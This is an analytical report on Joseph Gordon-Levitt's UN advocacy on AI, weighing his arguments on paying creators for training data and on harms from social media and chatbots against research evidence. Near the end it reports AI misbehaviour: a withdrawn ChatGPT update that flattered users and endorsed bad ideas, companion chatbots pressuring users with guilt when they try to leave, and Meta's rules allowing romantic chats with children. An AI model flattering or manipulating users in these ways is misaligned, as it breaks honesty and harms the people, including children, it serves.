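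This is a better defence of celebrity advocacy than most, because he claims only to have done the reading and not to have any authority of his own. But it works only if he passes on what these people think, and he does so only in part. Russell argues in his book that a social media algorithm designed to maximise clicks can end up changing what users want, because predictable users click more. That is close to what Gordon-Levitt told the General Assembly. But the book is mainly about very capable machines that pursue badly chosen goals, which could be dangerous even if the people who built them meant well. According to Ray, Gordon-Levitt said in the interview that "we shouldn't be scared of an AI" and should worry about the people building it. A viewer who relied on him instead of reading the book he recommends would miss its main argument.

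When the Times asked what worried him most about AI, he objected that reducing these concerns to "one sound bite of fear" was part of the problem, and said his real worries were more complicated and more boring. He then briefly named some: the decline of democracy, the decline of human empathy, and companies betting that they will take over the whole economy, which he said would be totalitarianism. The press reduced his concerns in roughly the way he had feared. Ray's article has a headline about AI models trained "to hijack your intimacy", a phrase from his warnings about chatbots.

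Gordon-Levitt was more modest about his own role. He said the danger was that people would be "confused or apathetic" while fast-moving businesses designed the future for their own profit. He saw communication as much of the remedy, and called it "ultimately kind of what acting or filmmaking is". Li Junhua had said something similar in March. Gordon-Levitt also hoped the UN could help regulate AI worldwide, which was optimistic given that the US government had recently rejected the idea in front of the General Assembly.

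### On his own account

Gordon-Levitt was already a campaigner when the UN appointed him. In 2025 he had co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns over the use of AI in entertainment. Combs's *UN appoints actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to new AI and tech role* described the post as an expansion of his "recent foray into technology activism", which included a news conference in Washington in February 2026 against Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts. Most of the news about him and AI that year was unrelated to the UN.

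In June 2026, Gordon-Levitt's name appeared on a leaked list of people whom Dialog had supposedly invited, along with the names of the actors Josh Brolin and Sophia Bush, according to Film News's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Sophia Bush address Dialog conference list*. Dialog is an invitation-only society, founded by the investors Peter Thiel and Auren Hoffman, whose conferences let prominent people talk off the record. The Hollywood Reporter had published information about it, and because Thiel has given large sums to right-wing causes in American politics, the story was embarrassing for celebrities with other views.

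Gordon-Levitt replied on Instagram on 18 June, according to Bland (2026) in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Comes Out About His Attendance in Peter Thiel's Clandestine Gatherings*. He confirmed attending two of the conferences but said he had never met Thiel or spoken to his representatives. He called himself and Thiel "political and ideological opposites". He said the guests had a wide variety of opinions and that trying to influence how AI develops means forming relationships with all kinds of people, because "sometimes it's productive to engage with those we oppose".

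That's a reasonable answer, and Bush's account supports part of it. She said she had learned that Thiel had not been involved for about 15 years, which doesn't fit well with Bland's description of the conferences as Thiel's. The secrecy is a more serious problem for a UN advocate, because the IGF holds its discussions in the open while Dialog offers influential people private ones. It isn't clear whether Gordon-Levitt attended before or after the UN appointed him, and attending an off-the-record conference would not in itself break the published terms of his role.

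On 27 August, TIME put him on its 2026 list of the hundred most influential people in AI (TIME, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, 2026). The list reflects an editorial judgement, so it is good evidence that he had become prominent in the debate but weak evidence that he had changed anything. At the magazine's dinner for the list in September, he said that the law should be shutting down today's AI companies, according to Dodds's *The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down* (2026). About a week later, he was due to speak at the UN about children.

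On 30 September, Gordon-Levitt posted an Instagram clip about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character whose makers promote it as an actress. Lavin (2026) reported in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck* that he argued a performance requires a performer, so Norwood is no more an actor than Donald Duck is. In his view, artists created both characters and deserve the credit.

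These activities are easy to sort into UN work and private work on paper, but the public has a harder time telling them apart because his UN title is also used when he acts privately. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank on science policy, gave him an award for advocacy on AI. Its *Actor, Director, UN Global Advocate for "Human-Centric Digital Governance"* introduced him by his UN role and listed three examples of his recent advocacy, which were his criticism of Meta's chatbots in September 2025, his support for a child-safety bill in Utah in January 2026, and his call to repeal Section 230 that February. None was a UN activity, and the first two happened before his term began, but someone who learned about him from that award could easily think he had done them for the UN.

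### Developing countries and the Nairobi meeting

There is very little public evidence of him doing the work the UN said it particularly wanted from him, with the NRIs and in developing countries. The Internet Governance Forum calls this outreach "a central dimension of the role", but in mid-2026 its page about him described his engagements in general terms and largely as plans, and named no local or youth forum he had worked with. His recorded contributions since March are a video for a meeting in Switzerland and one or two appearances in New York.

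He may have done more. Local forums are often small and run by volunteers, and a video call with a youth group might appear only on the group's own social media. The Africa IGF in Accra in November would have been an obvious occasion, but it is unclear whether he took part. But publicity is the purpose of the role, so outreach that is hard to find achieves little of what the UN wanted.

The omission is also a missed opportunity. At the December 2025 sitting where Gordon-Levitt spoke, the representative of the IGF's Leadership Panel called the NRIs the most important means of reaching the world's most underrepresented communities. Gordon-Levitt said social media had often hurt these communities most, and they could tell him whether they agree or worry more about the price of data.

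His best chance to meet their organisers is the IGF's next annual meeting, the first of his term, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. CADE's *Registration opens for IGF 2026 in Nairobi* does not mention him, and the IGF had apparently not announced a part for him by early December. Participants can attend online, so he could appear remotely, as he did in Geneva.

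## Should people be paid when AI is trained on their work?

Gordon-Levitt thinks people should be paid when AI is trained on their work, and this was the first argument he brought to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). In his speech at Lillestrøm, he said that "your digital self should belong to you". He meant people's writings, voices, connections, experiences and ideas, according to the captions in the IGF's *IGF 2025* (2025). He added that any economic value from this data should be "shared with the humans that produce it".

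Owning your data and getting a share of the income are separate demands, because only an owner can refuse to let a company use the data. Gordon-Levitt usually asks for both. *Your digital self should belong to you* (Gordon-Levitt, 2025) called for attribution, compensation and permission, and compared internet users to serfs on a king's land. The comparison suits social media, where a platform can cut creators off from their audience, better than it suits AI training. A novelist still has her novel after a company copies it, unlike a farmer whose field a king has taken. She loses money only if the model's output competes with her work or if she could have sold a licence.

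### Where the idea came from

Gordon-Levitt first argued for such payments in July 2023, during the Hollywood strikes, in a Washington Post essay titled "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you". He based the idea on residuals, the payments that actors, writers and directors get when someone reuses a production they worked on. If an AI program could generate a whole film, he wrote, the people who made the films in its training data would deserve "a substantial piece" of the revenue. He argued that doctors, engineers and almost anyone else who works with a computer should also be paid when AI uses their work.

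In the essay, quoted by Fox News, Gordon-Levitt admitted that the scheme would need "technology that doesn't exist yet" and would have to track billions of people and their "microcents". He wanted lawmakers to require the payments because he thought companies had no incentive to make them.

Much of this comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. Gordon-Levitt credited him at the Sundance film festival in early 2026, in a conversation published as HITRECORD's *Hollywood Reporter*, and said he had read Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* while playing Edward Snowden. Lanier argued in that 2013 book that companies should make small continuing payments to people whose information they use. One of his examples was automatic translation, which depends on sentences that human translators wrote and takes work away from those translators.

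The economist Glen Weyl developed the idea with Lanier and three colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They wrote that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of online activity that the companies are free to collect. They wanted society to treat it as labour and pay for it, with something like trade unions to bargain for users, because one person's data is worth too little to bargain with.

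If training data is treated as property rather than labour, people can sell it once and for all, and those who need money will sell it cheaply. Gordon-Levitt talks about ownership, but residuals are closer to the labour model, since Hollywood's unions won them by bargaining and most actors don't own the films they appear in.

### How the money could reach people

The simplest method is a one-off licence. A publisher and an AI company agree on a price for a set of works, the publisher hands over the files, the company trains its model, and the payments stop. This suits owners of large catalogues, because no company will negotiate with every blogger separately. Gordon-Levitt told his Lisbon audience he worried about such "one and done buyouts" in the news business, which he said forgave years of past theft.

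A collective pool works more like royalties for music on the radio. A law or an agreement sets a percentage of revenue, AI companies pay it to a collecting society, creators register their works, and the society divides the money by a formula. Nobody has to look inside the model. But the formula will be somewhat arbitrary, and people will exploit it. If the society pays by the word, for example, it will reward people who publish a lot of filler. STIM, the Swedish music rights society, launched a collective licence for AI in September 2025 that also requires companies to use software that traces outputs back to songs.

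Gordon-Levitt prefers that people be paid according to how much their work contributes to a model's output. The AI company would record every work in its training data and who made it. Each time the model produced something that earned money, software would estimate how much each work had contributed, rank the works and divide a share of the income accordingly.

He told the Sundance audience that YouTube already does something like this, splitting its advertising revenue in half and paying all its creators. He was roughly right about the split, as creators get 55 per cent on ordinary videos, but YouTube shares this money only with channels big enough to join its partner programme. YouTube also has a much easier job than an AI company would, because it knows which video each advertisement appeared with. HITRECORD has a similar advantage, as its members can see whose work they are building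 on.

### Can anyone measure a contribution?

Training an AI model involves tiny adjustments to billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Every document in the training data affects the same parameters, so the finished model contains no record of who contributed what. Researchers have to estimate each contribution afterwards or track it during training.

One way to measure how much a work contributes to a model is to train the model again without it, but this is far too expensive to do for every work, and it gives poor answers when works overlap. Suppose two bakers have written similar guides to making bread. A model trained on only one of the guides earns $60, a model trained on both earns $80, and a model trained on neither earns nothing. Removing one guide costs the company only $20, so each baker would get credit for $20, and neither would get credit for the remaining $40.

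Data Shapley values fix this problem. They are named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the total across every order in which the contributors could join. Whichever baker comes first adds $60, and the other adds $20. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets $40, for a total of $80.

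Calculating the values exactly is difficult because there are so many combinations of contributors. Two bakers have only four, counting the one with neither, but 30 contributors have more than a billion. Researchers therefore use samples and shortcuts. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang and colleagues estimated the values while a model was training, with little extra computation, but they tested this on small models about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

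Influence functions are another shortcut. They estimate, without retraining the model, how its parameters would shift if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the probability of a particular output. But the method relies on training having settled on a single best solution, which isn't true of large models, so estimates that were already approximate become less accurate.

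In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that typical outputs depended on many passages rather than a handful, and that a passage's estimated influence fell to almost nothing if its key phrases came in the opposite order. If pay were based on these estimates, a writer could lose it because of the order of her phrases. Li and colleagues concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the method mostly did poorly.

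Chang and colleagues at Google got further in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), searching all 160 billion tokens, or word fragments, in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. So the writer who explained a fact most clearly may not be the one who influenced the model most, and the designers of a payment scheme would have to choose which of them to pay.

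In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds for word-for-word matches with a model's output. It can do this because the institute publishes its training data, which the largest companies don't do. It detects copying but can't show that a passage in the training data caused an output.

These methods are useful for research, but I wouldn't use them to decide how much to pay each person. Roughly dividing the money between large groups of works is more realistic, since ten catalogues have only 1,024 combinations. Gordon-Levitt said in Lisbon that AI companies call attribution impossible only because it would hurt their profits. A few months later, at Sundance, he said the technology to track inputs to outputs had not been built yet, which fits the evidence better.

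His description of AI as a recombination of human work is also incomplete. He likes the term "collective intelligence", which he credits to the researcher Divya Siddarth. The term fairly describes the first stage of training, when a model learns from text that people wrote. But companies now also train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. People's work is still the foundation, though its share of the final product is hard to estimate.

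### How much would people get?

The best-known payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is $3,109 for each of the 482,460 eligible works. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of them, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. After lawyers' fees of about $101.56 million, about $3,175 remains for each claimed work, before other costs.

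The first instalment, due in the week of 23 November 2026, was $2,203.56 per work, or about 70 per cent of the total. Trade book authors normally split the money equally with their publishers, so a novelist would get about $1,100 at first and perhaps $1,570 in total.

The settlement covers how Anthropic acquired and copied the books in the past, and the company has stated that the pirated files were not in the training data of any model it sold, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The payment is therefore not a going rate for training, and the settlement doesn't license any future use. Many writers got nothing, because a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office.

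If a law instead required OpenAI to share 10 per cent of its revenue with everyone each year, the total would be $1.3 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Gordon-Levitt's principle covers everyone who produces data, and about 5.5 billion people are online, so an equal share would be 24 cents a year. The table also shows the payments if OpenAI shared half its revenue, as in his YouTube example, or if fewer people qualified.

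| Who shares the money | Each gets, if OpenAI shares 10% | Each gets, if OpenAI shares 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 billion internet users | $0.24 a year | $1.18 a year |
| 100 million professional creators (an invented figure) | $13 a year | $65 a year |
| The owners of the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement | $2,695 a year per work | $13,473 a year per work |

Supporters can reply, correctly, that payments needn't be equal and that the pool will grow as AI companies do. People with unusual and valuable work could earn much more than the average, which is what Lanier has in mind. But even if AI companies took in $1 trillion a year and shared a tenth of it, an equal split would be about $18 per person a year. Gordon-Levitt suggested in 2023 that residuals could provide "much-needed economic relief" to people who lose their jobs to AI. Residuals might help some artists, but they could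 not replace many people's wages, and ordinary taxes and benefits would do that better.

### Is training on copyrighted work legal?

AI companies say they already have the right to train on published work. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". To decide whether copying qualifies, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the work. According to Ohio State University Libraries, the purpose and the market effect have mattered most in the AI cases.

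In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case against Anthropic that training the company's chatbot, Claude, on the books was fair use, but keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The piracy exposed Anthropic to damages that could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars, which explains why it settled for $1.5 billion after winning on training.

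Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but for a narrower reason. He thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but the authors suing Meta had not provided enough evidence of that flooding. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, blames their loss on "poor lawyering".

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its own service, Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's search engine was not generative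 AI, since it only returned passages from existing judgments, so the ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots is fair use.

Creators' groups disagree about the decision. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use.

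Larger cases are still open. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works and were waiting for a ruling in November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has taken the companies' side. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that, in a case about song lyrics, a judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence in one hearing in October but called its arguments "slippery" in another.

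Gordon-Levitt has called unpaid training a "clear case of theft", according to Deseret News. No court has gone that far, and Alsup's ruling contradicts him. Part of the disagreement is about whether a model learns as a person does. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that restricting training would endanger everyone's freedom to learn from existing works. Gordon-Levitt replies that AI products are not people and that the law should not protect "their algorithmic data-crunching" the way it protects human ingenuity. I think his argument is stronger here. A person who learns from novels can write only a few of their own, while a company can sell a model's output to millions of people at once. That is a reason to treat the two differently, though it doesn't establish how much anyone should be paid.

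He wants legislators to change the law, which weakens the rulings as an objection to his proposal. But the rulings still affect bargaining, because a company that can legally train on a book it has bought has little reason to pay the author again.

Fair use is an American doctrine, but Gordon-Levitt's UN role is international. The European Union lets rights holders opt out of most commercial data mining, while Japan allows much training without permission. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics. A worldwide payment scheme would have to reconcile these legal systems, which the Internet Governance Forum has no power to do.

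### Small developers, China and the middlemen

Payment rules could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI can afford licences and a department to administer them, but a university laboratory can't. A percentage of revenue would be easier on small developers than a fixed fee, since a start-up with no sales would owe nothing. Lawmakers could also exempt small firms from the tracking requirements. Free models are harder to deal with because their developer may earn nothing while thousands of other businesses make money from them, so lawmakers would have to decide who pays.

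Gordon-Levitt has also heard a Silicon Valley executive argue that there is no time to pay artists because America would lose to China. He told the Lisbon audience that there was "a kernel of truth" in this, but that AI is advancing gradually and no equivalent of the Hiroshima bomb will decide the contest in a day. Gradual progress leaves time to design a payment scheme, but a company that pays for data will still be at some disadvantage against one that doesn't.

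The objection I find most troubling is that the money might go to the wrong people. Studios usually own the films that actors and writers make for them, so a studio can license a film to an AI company and keep the proceeds unless a contract requires it to share them. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and let OpenAI use Disney characters in its video generator, according to PYMNTS. During the 2023 strike, the screenwriter John August, speaking for the Writers Guild, asked officials to remember human authors "and not just the corporations who employ them".

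Residuals are a good answer for people with strong unions, because a union can demand a share of whatever the studio receives. They are not much help to a freelance illustrator, or to the doctors and engineers in Gordon-Levitt's essay. For them, lawmakers would have to create a right to payment that creators can't sign away.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

Gordon-Levitt now pursues these aims through the Creators Coalition on AI, which he launched in December 2025 with others including the actor Natasha Lyonne, the director Daniel Kwan and the producer Janet Yang. The coalition asks for transparency, fair pay, protection for creative workers and safeguards against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of people. The A.V. Club notes that the coalition isn't against AI. Supporters of the coalition include Ben Affleck, who has used generative AI in his film-making.

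The coalition's launch statement, quoted in No Film School's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Breaks Down Why AI’s Current Model Fails Creators*, distinguishes people who want to adopt AI "fast" from those who want to do it "right", and explicitly draws no line between labour and corporations. That makes the alliance broad, but workers and studios will want different things when there is licensing money to divide.

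Gordon-Levitt often describes two teenagers in Mumbai who use AI to make a film that looks as good as *The Avengers*. He likes the idea, but wants the people whose work was used to train the AI to get a share if the film makes money. He adds that the teenagers need the same protection, because an AI company could otherwise train on their film without paying them.

He applied the same reasoning to Tilly Norwood, the synthetic "actress", in the clip that the press reported on in October 2026. Lavin reported that he described such characters as the output of an algorithm that recombines human work "taken without consent, without compensation". Eline Van der Velden, whose studio Particle 6 created Norwood, has called the character "a new paintbrush" and "experimentation, not substitution".

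They may agree more than it seems, because calling something a paintbrush also implies that it isn't an actor. They mainly disagree about who else deserves credit and money besides Van der Velden's studio. Gordon-Levitt's comparison with Donald Duck is less helpful here than he thinks, because Disney owns the character and didn't name the animators on screen in its early Donald Duck cartoons.

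## Do platforms and AI companions do the harm he describes?

Gordon-Levitt's other main argument is that digital services harm the people who use them. It concerns far more people than his campaign to pay artists does. He made the argument to the General Assembly in December 2025 and has since repeated it in interviews, at conferences and in a video for the UN. The UN wants him to improve public understanding, so it matters how much of the argument is true.

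He starts with advertising. A service funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay, so the company designs it to "hook you, keep you, and serve you ads", as he put it in a Sundance conversation that HITRECORD published. In the UN video, quoted in Reason's *Social Media Panic Lands Joseph Gordon-Levitt a U.N. Gig*, he blames social media for an epidemic of loneliness and poor mental health, and for growing polarisation and authoritarianism. He says AI companies are copying this business model and will do even more damage.

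He doesn't expect the companies to fix this themselves. He told a conference run by Fortune that a company that puts the public good first may lose to "a competitor who's taking the low road". This is a standard argument for regulation, and it is sound if the low road is both more profitable and harmful.

### Do companies design their services to hold attention?

Social media companies do the harm he describes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets about 98 per cent of its revenue from advertising. Its ranking software estimates how likely each user is to click on, comment on or keep watching each available post, combines these estimates into a score, and shows each user the highest-scoring posts first.

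The best evidence that this keeps people on the platforms comes from an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. For three months they gave a random group of users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram than people with the ordinary feed.

Gordon-Levitt goes further and calls the feeds addictive, comparing them to slot machines, which keep people playing because nobody can predict when the next reward will come. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested a similar claim in 2022. They offered American smartphone users money to cut down, or a tool for limiting their own use. From the responses, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spend on social media, which is a large share, though people apparently choose to spend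 the rest.

Companies sometimes make changes that reduce the time people spend on their platforms. In early 2018 Facebook said it had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. Gordon-Levitt exaggerates a little when he says that companies design their algorithms "completely" to be addictive, but his account of the incentives is well supported.

### Does social media make people lonely or depressed?

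People who use social media heavily report slightly worse mental health on average. This correlation could arise because unhappy people spend more time on their phones. To find out whether social media is the cause, researchers have to choose at random who gives it up.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards they asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

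Leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group past about 2 per cent of the others. Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, which could be chance, given that the researchers tested 61 outcomes.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) had found a somewhat larger benefit in a smaller trial before the 2018 midterm elections. The table compares these results with two other changes in mood, though only roughly, because the researchers used different indexes.

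| Change | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.041 better |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.060 better |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 better |
| An average psychological intervention | 0.27 better |
| Young people's emotional state, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 worse |

Effects this small would explain only a minor part of the decline among young people. But the trials may understate the harm, because someone who quits Instagram on their own still has friends on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $47 to give up Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $10 for everyone to leave together. Gordon-Levitt similarly says that parents find it hard to refuse a child something every classmate has.

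His explanation of how the harm happens has less support. Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones in the 2020 trial and found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. So any benefit didn't come from using their phones less and seeing friends instead.

Facebook's early history also complicates his argument. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, so an algorithm that maximised attention can't have been responsible. Braghieri and his colleagues thought the cause was probably that students compared themselves unfavourably with one another.

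The evidence on loneliness is thin. The 2020 trial included no question about it. In the 2018 trial, people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone, and they were not clearly less lonely. Melissa Hunt and colleagues found less loneliness among students who limited themselves to ten minutes a day on each of three platforms, but their study had only 143 participants.

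### What about teenagers?

The Facebook and Instagram trials included only adults, but Gordon-Levitt worries most about children. He recommends *The Anxious Generation* by Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, who blames smartphones and social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. Other psychologists, notably Candice Odgers, reply that the research doesn't support that claim.

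Recent reviews haven't settled the dispute. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to assess claims like Haidt's. Nearly all agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use goes along with attention problems, but they saw only limited evidence that it deprives teenagers of time with other people. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled about thirty randomised trials the same year and found that cutting down on social media improved well-being slightly, though few of the trials included minors.

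Studies that follow children over several years have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues found that American children who increased their social media use had more symptoms of depression a year later, while depression didn't predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms. Neither team could assign children at random to different levels of use, so other changes in the children's lives may have affected both results.

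Gordon-Levitt's critics cite teenagers' own views of social media. Reason magazine points to a 2022 Pew Research Center poll in which 32 per cent of American teenagers said social media had a mostly positive effect on their lives, 9 per cent said mostly negative, and 59 per cent said neither.

A poll like this is good evidence of how teenagers feel about social media but poor evidence of what it does to them, because a teenager can't compare her life with one in which she never joined Instagram. Most of them evidently don't feel damaged by it, but even 9 per cent is nearly two million people. The same teenagers were more negative about its effect on their peers, with 32 per cent saying the effect on people their age was mostly negative. When Pew asked again in autumn 2024, that figure had risen to 48 per cent, and 14 per cent said the effect on themselves was mostly negative.

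I think his claim about mental health is partly supported. Giving up social media makes adults slightly happier on average, and some groups may benefit more. Allcott and colleagues found signs that women under 25 benefited more from giving up Instagram. But nobody has shown that social media caused an epidemic of mental illness or loneliness.

### Does it polarise people and help authoritarians?

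In the 2018 trial, people who left Facebook ended up with views on political issues that were 0.16 standard deviations less polarised. They also knew less about the news, and their dislike of the other party didn't clearly change. But in a separate paper on the political results of the much larger 2020 trial, Allcott and colleagues reported that leaving Facebook or Instagram had effects on polarisation close to zero.

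The 2020 feed experiments were just as unfavourable to Gordon-Levitt's view. Showing people the newest posts first reduced their time on the platforms but did not measurably change how polarised they were. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, the users' opinions stayed much the same.

Meta helped run these experiments, so the results call for some caution, although the independent academics took no pay from the company and had the final say over the analysis. Chhandasi Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The ordinary feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual when researchers compared it with the alternatives.

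Researchers have since found that changing X users' feeds can change their political attitudes. In 2024 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of about 1,250 users. After ten days, people who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to opponents or to democracy felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Germain Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks moved them towards conservative positions on some issues but did not make them dislike the other party more.

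Most of this research comes from the United States, and results elsewhere can be quite different. In Bosnia, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for about a week thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed. One likely reason is that some who left met few members of those groups offline.

His claim about authoritarianism is much larger, and experiments that last a few weeks can't test it. In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies, most of them correlational. They found that digital media use often went along with populism and distrust of institutions in established democracies, but more often with political participation and knowledge in newer democracies and autocracies. That difference is important for an advocate with a particular duty to developing countries, and Gordon-Levitt tends to leave it out.

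The evidence partly supports his claim about polarisation, since what a feed shows can shift people's political feelings a little. It does not establish his claim that social media caused a rise in authoritarianism.

### Are AI companies copying the business model?

Gordon-Levitt said at Sundance that even new AI companies were running "the same exact business models" as social media. He is right about the older companies. Meta sells advertising. Since December 2025, it has used what people tell its AI assistant in most countries to choose which ads they see. Google, which makes the Gemini models, also earns most of its money from advertising.

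He is mostly wrong about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI earned nearly all of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions and business customers, and ChatGPT carried no advertising when he addressed the General Assembly. In January 2026 the company said it would test advertisements on American users of its free version and cheapest plan. By late March these were earning at a rate of about $100 million a year, well under 1 per cent of its total revenue. The share may have grown since, and OpenAI has moved towards the model he describes. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and in February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

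He also said that these companies use "the same exact algorithms" as social media, which is inaccurate. A feed's software ranks existing posts by how likely they are to hold someone's attention, while a chatbot generates new text. Its developer first trains it to predict text and then adjusts it to give answers that people or other software rate highly. Developers don't have to aim for long conversations at either stage.

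They can still end up with something similar. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks. Companion apps also have a reason to keep their users, since many charge subscriptions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots answered more than a third of them with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving.

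A company can make a manipulative chatbot without selling ads. That fits Gordon-Levitt's broader worry about profit but not his account of the business model, which the evidence only partly supports.

### Synthetic intimacy and Meta's chatbot rules

Gordon-Levitt uses the term "synthetic intimacy" for the feeling of closeness that companies build chatbots to produce. A chatbot can remember people's problems and tell them it cares, which he thinks holds their attention even better than a feed that can only show them things that interest them. In December 2025, he said companies want to "sort of form a relationship with the users", according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* (2025).

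He had used the phrase that September in a New York Times opinion video, replying to a recording in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". He published the longer original through HitRecord as *I co-starred with Mark Zuckerberg in a new video*. In it, he read out examples from Meta's internal rules for chatbots and said that Zuckerberg should stand trial for child abuse.

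Meta did have these chatbot rules, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed in August 2025. They were more than 200 pages long, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. They allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children that they were attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

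Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. He admitted Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company would not release the revised rules.

Stone was less conciliatory about the video. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI*, he asked what qualified an "actor and filmmaker" to discuss AI and accused him of "a bunch of inaccurate claims", without naming any. He suggested that the real reason for the video was Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, a former board member of Meta's competitor OpenAI. The Times replied that the video had disclosed her OpenAI connection and that it had no bearing on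 the argument. McCauley is an unlikely reason for loyalty to OpenAI, since she helped remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost her board seat after he returned.

Stone could have found some inaccuracies, though they don't make the rules any more defensible. Gordon-Levitt said that Meta let its products "pursue" romantic relationships with children, but in the examples he read out, chatbots were replying to a child who had raised the subject. He left out the limit for children under 13. He also said that a spokesperson had apologised, when Stone had actually told Reuters that such conversations should never have been allowed.

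His larger claim, that Meta designed its algorithms "to prey on kids", needs more evidence than the document provides. There is good evidence that Meta's staff approved rules permitting these conversations, but not that they did so to attract children and sell advertising. Meta could presumably find out how many children had such conversations, but it has not published a figure. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

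### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

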